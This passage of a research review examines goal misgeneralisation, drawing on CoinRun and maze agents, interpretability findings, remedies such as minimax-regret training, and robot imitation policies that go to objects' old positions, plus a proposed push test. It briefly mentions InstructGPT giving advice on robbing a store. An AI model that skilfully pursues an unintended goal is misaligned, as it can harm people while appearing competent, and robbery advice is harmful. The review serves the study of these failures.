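The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. It even covers image classifiers, and Shah and colleagues include one that learned to detect snow instead of wolves because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow.

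The third condition excludes models that break down. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and did much worse than an agent moving at random.

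Researchers do not always apply this condition strictly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case of goal misgeneralisation in a grid world where the target was always in the top-right corner during training. The agent got stuck when the target or the lava moved. Getting stuck looks more like a failure of capability under Shah and colleagues' definition.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a mathematical test for the same distinction. It compares two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. One is a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, and the other is a mixture of "devices", which follow fixed rules from observation to action. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward is low and, on average,

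$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

On paths constructed in a grid world, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that a direct path to the target's old position came from a goal-directed agent, and 6.7% for a path that mostly wandered. The result depends on which rules count as devices. Here, devices could detect only the type of square in front of them, so a direct route to a distant square was hard to explain as a device's behavior.

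The test also doesn't define "low reward". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) suggests comparing an agent's performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. By that standard, the CoinRun agent does no harm when it misses a coin, because nobody would have collected the coin without it, but the agent that follows a bad guide does harm because it collects penalties.

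### Whether "goal" is the right word

The maze agent may have learned only a habit of moving up and to the right, along with a separate tendency to approach cheese, rather than a goal of reaching the top-right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 area at the top right.

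The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese lay outside that area and the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them and misgeneralised in the rest. It was more likely to reach cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for path length. Predictions of its choice based on three distances were right 82.4% of the time.

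In a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of numbers computed from the image) tracked the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' values with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze.

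Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that which one it pursues depends on the situation. However, the channels may only record where the cheese is, while later parts of the network determine whether the agent goes there. In one example, the researchers copied in values from a maze with cheese far from the corner, and the agent did not go to that cheese's location. A follow-up, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, found that many channels in the last convolutional layer indicate a direction to move. When the cheese was outside the familiar area, they often indicated the direction of the top right instead.

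These findings are as consistent with two learned tendencies as with two goals. But the agent did not have a fixed routine, since every maze was different and required a new route. The word "goal" is useful to the extent that it helps predict what an agent will do in new situations.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured this predictive value. They trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze, or first one and then another, and gave them choices between 276 pairs of objects. They then assigned each object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

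$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the model predicts that the agent will choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. For pairs not used to fit the scores, the model correctly predicted the more frequent choice 89.73% of the time. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this.

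Preferences learned in the first stage of training often persisted after the second. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem, so the preferred feature may depend on the objects and training. Brown and Young used one network design and trained each agent only once. Their scores measure only the agents' choices, which could come from either a goal or a consistent set of habits.

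### Asking for help and guessing the reward

Some remedies aim to correct an agent after training. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask for help from a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, when it was uncertain which move to make. The help improved the results, but the first agent asked most often at the far wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better. Asking when observations looked unusual did only about as well as asking at random.

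To find out why, the researchers trained another network on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. When it received the screen image, it asked in 11.4% of timesteps with a coin present and never without one. When it received the first agent's internal features instead, it asked less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin, unlike the maze network's internal state, which did represent the cheese. But the features they used came from a layer near the end of the network, so earlier layers may still have detected the coin.

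Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward. Their method, ACE, compared these levels with the training levels and produced two guesses about what the reward was for: getting the coin or reaching the right-hand end. A person chose one, and the agent then trained on it for another 100,000 timesteps. It collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued both guesses, without a person choosing between them, collected it in 65.42%.

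The original training lasted 200 million timesteps, so the extra training was very short. The improvement suggests that the agent already had much of the necessary skill, as Shah and colleagues' first condition requires. ACE is proprietary to the researchers' company, so the result is hard for others to check.

### Training on the levels where the goals differ

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training may produce an agent that misgeneralises when two goals recommend the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in new situations. The proof assumes that training may produce any capable agent that performs optimally on the training situations. It does not show how likely misgeneralisation is.

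Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider training in which a few levels do distinguish the goals. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most one point in each of those levels, so its average score is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can therefore produce this agent.

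Their alternative trains the agent on the levels where it does worst compared with what is possible. In level $\theta$, the regret of a policy $\pi$ is the gap between its expected score $V$ and the best achievable one:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax-regret training searches for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible, while a second process, the adversary, selects the levels with the highest regret. If the agent always goes to the corner, the adversary selects levels with the cheese elsewhere, and the agent's loss can rise from 0.01 to nearly 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy can observe the whole level and is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum, it is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best score on any mixture of the available levels.

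They tested the idea in three grid worlds. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training misgeneralised unless about 10% of levels distinguished the two goals, while every regret-based method worked with 1%. Ordinary training also needed about 10% in a keys-and-chests task, but only 1% in a third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

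The strongest regret-based method could edit levels as well as replay them, and used the exact best score for each level. It worked at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000. But exact best scores are rarely available. On the keys and chests task, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it estimated those scores from the agent's own past results, because the agent seldom scored high in the levels that mattered.

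If the original mixture contains no distinguishing levels, the adversary must be able to create them through its edits. The method also requires the reward to be correct in these rare levels.

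## Whether a robot's shortcut is a misgeneralised goal

The CoinRun agent and the robot policies failed for similar reasons. The training signal was correct in each case, since the game rewarded only reaching the coin and the demonstrators did fetch the pen, the cup or the apple. But at least two rules fitted that signal about equally well, and training produced one that nobody intended. Shah and colleagues describe this as two settings of a network's parameters that both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. The result depends on the tendencies of the network and the training method, and partly on chance.

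Robotics researchers usually call such failures shortcuts, causal confusion or an imbalance between inputs. *CIVIL* comes close to the idea of a misgeneralised goal. It describes a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup always stands next to a bowl, and so finds the cup by its position relative to the bowl. The paper concludes that such a robot can learn what to do but not why. *GIFT* (2026) uses the word "misgeneralization", but for a reward function, learned from people, that becomes unreliable in new situations. No published paper seems to apply the definition of goal misgeneralisation to robot policies that neglect an input, so any such classification is an inference from the experiments.

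### Inputs and aims

Which inputs a policy depends on is a separate question from what its behaviour is directed at. The earlier one-dimensional example can show the difference. Let $h_s$ be the hand's position according to the state input and $h_v$ its position as estimated from the image. One policy computes

$$a=k\left(0.40-\frac{h_s+h_v}{2}\right)$$

The first policy uses both inputs equally, but it sends the hand to 0.40 m wherever the object is. A second policy computes $a=k(x_\ell-h_s)$, where $x_\ell$ is the object's position according to a list it receives. It uses no image but reaches the object whenever the list is correct. If the list is wrong, the hand goes to the wrong place, although the policy is still directed at the object.

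Both faults occur in trained systems:

| | Directed at the object | Directed at something else |
|---|---|---|
| Uses several inputs | The intended policy | The first policy above |
| Follows one input | RageVLA, when its list of object positions was false | The CoinRun agent |

The CoinRun agent's only input channel was its image, so it could not have neglected one channel in favour of another, but it still ran to the right. OpenVLA also has no state input, and it failed every test in which objects swapped places.

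The distinction affects which remedy will work. Demonstrations with the object in other places would change where the first policy sends the hand, but making the policy use its inputs more evenly would not. The remedy for the second policy is a more reliable source for the object's position, or an additional source.

### The definition applied to nine cases

The table applies the conditions of Shah and colleagues' definition to the main experiments.

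| Case | Was the feedback correct? | Did skill survive the change? | Does another goal predict the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that copies its last action | Yes | Partly: it drove but had trouble restarting | "Repeat the last action" predicts the stalls but is hardly a task |
| Pen on a raised or lowered table | Yes | Unclear: every trial failed until researchers corrected the height reading | Perhaps "go to the remembered height", but success counts cannot confirm it |
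| Image branch weakened by the state input | Yes | Partly: success fell, most of all with moved objects | None identified |
| Gripper that closed on nothing | Yes | Yes: the arm carried on to the box | "Take the closed gripper to the box" fits 46 of 50 trials |
| Humanoid that used the wrong hand | Yes | Yes: it still reached for the apple | "Use the hand that goes with this posture" fits 7 of 8 attempts at one pose |
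| Objects that swapped places | Yes | Partly: the gripper went to a definite place and closed | "Go where the requested object stood in training" fits 197 of pi-0's 200 trials |
| Camera angle that determined the task | Yes | Mostly | "Do the task that goes with this view" fits 99% of pi-0's simulated trials |
| Covered or frozen cameras | Yes | Often not | None: these tests measure dependence on inputs |
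| CoinRun | Yes | Yes | "Move right" fits, even beyond the wall |

For an imitator, feedback is correct if the recorded action was right for the situation in which the demonstrator took it. This can be hard to establish. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store although its developers had trained it to be harmless. The model may have learned the goal of being informative. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred that answer, in which case the feedback was incorrect. Similarly, if some demonstrators had missed the cup and carried on to the box, and those recordings had stayed in the dataset, a robot that did the same would be imitating them correctly.

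The raised-table failure is a weaker candidate for a misgeneralised goal than the failures with the empty gripper or the wrong hand. Correcting one number restored success in every trial without retraining, so the policy still had the necessary skill. But the success counts do not show whether the hand stopped at the old height, as it would if the policy were pursuing a remembered goal, or wandered.

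The empty-gripper case is ambiguous in a different way. The policy may have been directed at bringing a closed gripper to the box, or at putting the cup in the box, with a state input that falsely indicated a grasp. In a person, we would call the second a mistaken belief rather than a wrong goal. When Li and colleagues set the state input to zero, the arm went back to the cup in most trials. This slightly favours the second description, although a zero may have resembled the reading for an open gripper. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't separate the two, because it is based only on the system's behaviour.

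A cleaner test would give the policy an accurate gripper reading and record whether the arm still went to the box. The gripper reading did change in the drop tests on LIBERO, but the results cover only task completion.

The humanoid's error lies more in how it acted than in the goal it pursued. Jung and Park describe the error as a change in the mode of action the policy selects, not just a deviation in its path, and add that it does not imply the policy ignores its cameras. The robot reached across its body for the right apple, and if it then put the apple on the plate, it achieved the intended goal using the wrong hand.

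The best candidates for misgeneralised goals in robots are therefore the policies that closed the gripper where the requested object had been in training, and those that did the task associated with the camera view. In both cases, the alternative goal is a specific outcome that differs from the intended one, and it predicts the policy's behaviour in nearly every trial.

A policy's behaviour can also fit an alternative goal when the intended one is impossible. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) tested policies by requesting one object when only another was present, with 20 trials for each pair. The policies grasped the object that was there almost unconditionally. The goal "grasp the object in view" predicts this behaviour well. But no policy could have fetched the missing object, and if the demonstrations never showed a robot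 declining a request, the feedback did not cover this situation.

### Pushing the arm 5 cm off course

When a robot's hand goes to an object's old location, the policy may be following a remembered destination or replaying a remembered movement. Only the first is goal-directed, in the sense that the policy would correct for a disturbance. An experimenter could tell them apart by pushing the arm 5 cm sideways early in the reach, letting go, and seeing whether the policy corrects for the push.

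Let $e_t$ be the hand's sideways distance from where it would have been without the push. A policy with a remembered destination $g$ commands $a_t=k(g-h_t)$, so a hand that is too far right receives a command with a leftward part. A policy that replays displacements commands a fixed list $d_1,d_2,\dots$ whatever the hand's position. The error then develops as follows:

$$\text{Destination: } e_{t+1}=(1-k)\,e_t \qquad\qquad \text{Replay: } e_{t+1}=e_t$$

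With $k=0.5$, the first policy reduces a 5 cm error to less than 2 mm in five steps. The second policy leaves the error at 5 cm.

The experimenter also has to move the object before the push, because a policy that finds the object with its cameras would recover too. Suppose the object was always straight ahead in training but is now 20 cm to the left, and the push is 5 cm to the right.

| What the policy does | Where the hand ends |
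|---|---|
| Finds the object | 20 cm to the left |
| Goes to a remembered place | Straight ahead |
| Replays displacements | 5 cm to the right |
| Loses its competence | No consistent place, or wherever it froze |

This form of the test works only for relative actions. If a policy replays a list of absolute target poses, the arm returns to its old path after the push and ends straight ahead, as it would with a remembered destination. Holding the arm still for a second would help distinguish the two cases. A replay that runs on elapsed time would jump to a later point on the path, while a policy directed at a destination would continue from where the hand is.

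Predicting actions in chunks also complicates the test. If the policy issued relative commands before the push, they will keep the arm 5 cm off until the next prediction, so the push has to come early enough for the policy to make several new predictions. The push also has to be small, since a large one could put the arm in a posture unlike any in the demonstrations.

A push moves the real arm, so the joint readings and camera images still agree afterwards. The result therefore indicates what the movement is directed at but not which input guides it. The experimenter could identify that input by repeating the test with the joint readings shifted so that they disagree with the images.

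Langosco and colleagues used similar reasoning in their grid world. The path that did not count as goal-directed under their mathematical test came from a policy that had memorised the route from one starting square and moved at random when it started elsewhere.

### Experiments that came close

No published study seems to have run the push test on a robot policy with a known shortcut, but several have disturbed a robot's arm for other reasons. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) displaced a simulated arm by 5 or 10 cm in a random horizontal direction while ten policies were carrying out instructions. In runs where the push occurred, success fell by an average of 5.6 points. A policy that replayed displacements would have missed by the full 5 or 10 cm and should have failed far more often, so these policies must usually have corrected their course. The object did not move, so the result does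 not show whether they were finding the object or returning to a remembered place. But the policies were trained in three scenes and tested in a fourth, which makes a remembered place less likely.

In other runs, Pakdamansavoji moved the target during the reach. The hand passed within 3 cm of the target's old position in only 27 of 150 failures (18%), not much more often than in successes (61 of 463, or 13%). It turned towards the new position within a few steps whether or not the run succeeded. This finding does not contradict the results from LIBERO, because the old position was where the object had stood moments earlier, not a place learned in training. It shows that when an object moves, a policy can fail without heading for the old position.

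The same study made a held block slip from the gripper in 11 to 26 cases per policy. This lowered success by an average of 4.9 points. The policies must usually have recovered, so not all learned policies carry on with an empty gripper.

Two other studies use suitable disturbances. *RoboRecover* (2026) adds random errors to the robot's movement commands during the first 150 steps, then lets the policy continue undisturbed. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) gives the joints of a real arm a random twist, records it, and repeats it exactly when testing the comparison method. Either could serve as the push test if researchers also moved the object and measured where the hand ended up.

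In *One-Shot Robust Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Visuomotor Tasks from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (2024), people dragged a robot's arm off course by hand. Under one imitation method the arm stopped moving, and under another it moved far outside the area of the demonstrations. Both outcomes look like a loss of competence. The paper's own method, MiLa, recovered because it chooses a destination from the camera image at the start of each step and keeps it fixed until the step ends. If someone moved the object mid-step, MiLa would presumably send the hand to the object's old position. Recovering from a push therefore doesn't show that a policy is directed at the right goal.

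In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) directly tested whether policies seek an object or replay a movement. They recorded pi-0.5's internal activations while a real arm did one task, then wrote them over the network's activations while it was supposed to do another. When they had moved the first task's object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the position from the recording in all 50 trials and either closed its gripper on nothing or picked up the wrong block. They conclude that the network contains movement programs tied to fixed coordinates.

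This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The researchers overwrote the last two of the 18 layers in the part that generates actions, at the positions of all 50 predicted actions, and reused the random noise from the recording. The network then had almost nothing but recorded values to base its output on, so it would have reproduced the recorded commands regardless of how it normally works. Without the overwriting, the same policy went to the moved object.

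### Whether an imitator can have a goal

One objection to calling any of these failures a misgeneralised goal is that behaviour cloning trains a policy to match recorded actions, not to achieve anything, so the goal may exist only in the observer's description.

Shah and colleagues' definition allows for this. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of explaining a system's behaviour by treating the system as if it had beliefs and goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also write that policies behave "as if in pursuit of" the wrong goal. One of Shah and colleagues' examples is Gopher, a language model that had received no reward for the task. Its prompt contained ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of exactly two unknowns before evaluating an expression. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was and then answered correctly.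 This behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

Another of their examples is an imaginary flight-booking assistant that learns from a customer's past choices. The customer likes cheap, nonstop daytime flights, but the few recorded choices also fit a preference for expensive, nonstop night flights. The assistant learns the second preference and picks the worst flight on the next list. Demonstrations alone can therefore leave a goal undetermined, just as a reward can.

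These examples do not fully answer the objection. Langosco and colleagues point out that capabilities and goals are hard to separate in supervised learning, which includes behaviour cloning. In reinforcement learning, they correspond roughly to knowing how the environment works and knowing what brings reward. Langosco and colleagues also argue that goal misgeneralisation requires varied training, because agents trained in uniform conditions tend to memorise sequences of actions. The CoinRun agent trained on many different levels, whereas the pen policy's demonstrations all used one table height and one holder position. After such narrow training, the policy may well be replaying a movement rather than aiming for a remembered destination, and only something like the push test can show which.

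The definition may also be too broad. Shah and colleagues apply it to a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, and suggest that its goal could be to detect rulers. If every regularity in a system's behaviour counts as a goal, calling it a goal explains nothing. For their examples, they require that the system perform a non-trivial task almost as well as possible, which would exclude the car that repeats its last action.

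A stricter requirement would be to state the supposed goal before a new experiment and check whether it predicts the result. If someone moves the box, the arm with the empty gripper should follow it if its goal is to reach the box, but not if its goal is to reach the box's usual place. Brown and Young made such predictions for agents in mazes, but the robot studies mostly propose an explanation after a failure has occurred.

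Some evidence suggests that robot policies trained by imitation select a task and produce movements in partly separate ways. Grant and colleagues found that overwriting the action-generating part of SmolVLA sent the arm to the wrong places, while overwriting its vision-language part tended to make the arm stall. In four of five models, when there was no instruction, an edit at the positions of the instruction's words restored the choice of task, but random edits did not. These results make it more reasonable to discuss a policy's target separately from its skill, but they do not show that the policy wants anything or plans ahead.

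### What the label adds to "distribution shift"

A second objection is that robotics already has enough names for these failures, since "distribution shift" covers test situations that differ from training situations. Guo and colleagues describe a similar dispute over causal confusion, which some earlier work attributed to the policy's own actions shifting its inputs. They note that under either name, each form of the problem has so far needed either its own remedy or the more laborious one of asking an expert for corrections during the robot's runs. None of the specific remedies has been shown to work on another form, and a new name will not change that.

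"Distribution shift" describes a change in the inputs, not how the policy responds. After the same change, one arm may freeze while another moves smoothly to the wrong place. This difference affects the choice of remedy. More demonstrations of grasping in the old layout could help a hand that reaches the right object but fumbles the grasp, but they would only reinforce the wrong rule in a hand that moves skilfully to the object's old place.

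The two failures can also do different amounts of harm. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incapable one causes only accidents. Shah and colleagues' agent, which followed a misleading partner, would have scored better by doing nothing. If a spoon has moved, a robot arm that freezes leaves the table as it was, but one that goes to the spoon's old place may pick up a knife that now lies there and hand it to someone. Its movements would look normal until the last moment, so a supervisor would have little warning.

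This argument has limits for a single robot arm, because incompetent movement can also be dangerous, as it was with the shop robot at new shelf positions. But in the camera-fault experiments, pi-0.5 disturbed other objects far more often when the wrist image was frozen, which is a plausible error, than when it was black, which is an obvious one. Those experiments involved a faulty input rather than a wrong goal, but in both situations the policy keeps acting when stopping would be safer.

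The label's main weakness, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, is that researchers cannot use it to predict which rule training will produce. Brown and Young therefore treat the problem as one of forecasting an agent's behaviour in new situations from a description of its training. For robots, the measure of how closely camera view and task are linked in a dataset is a first step towards such forecasts. It indicates whether a shortcut is available, but not whether a policy will use it. SmolVLA and pi-0 were trained on the same linked data, and only pi-0 followed the view.
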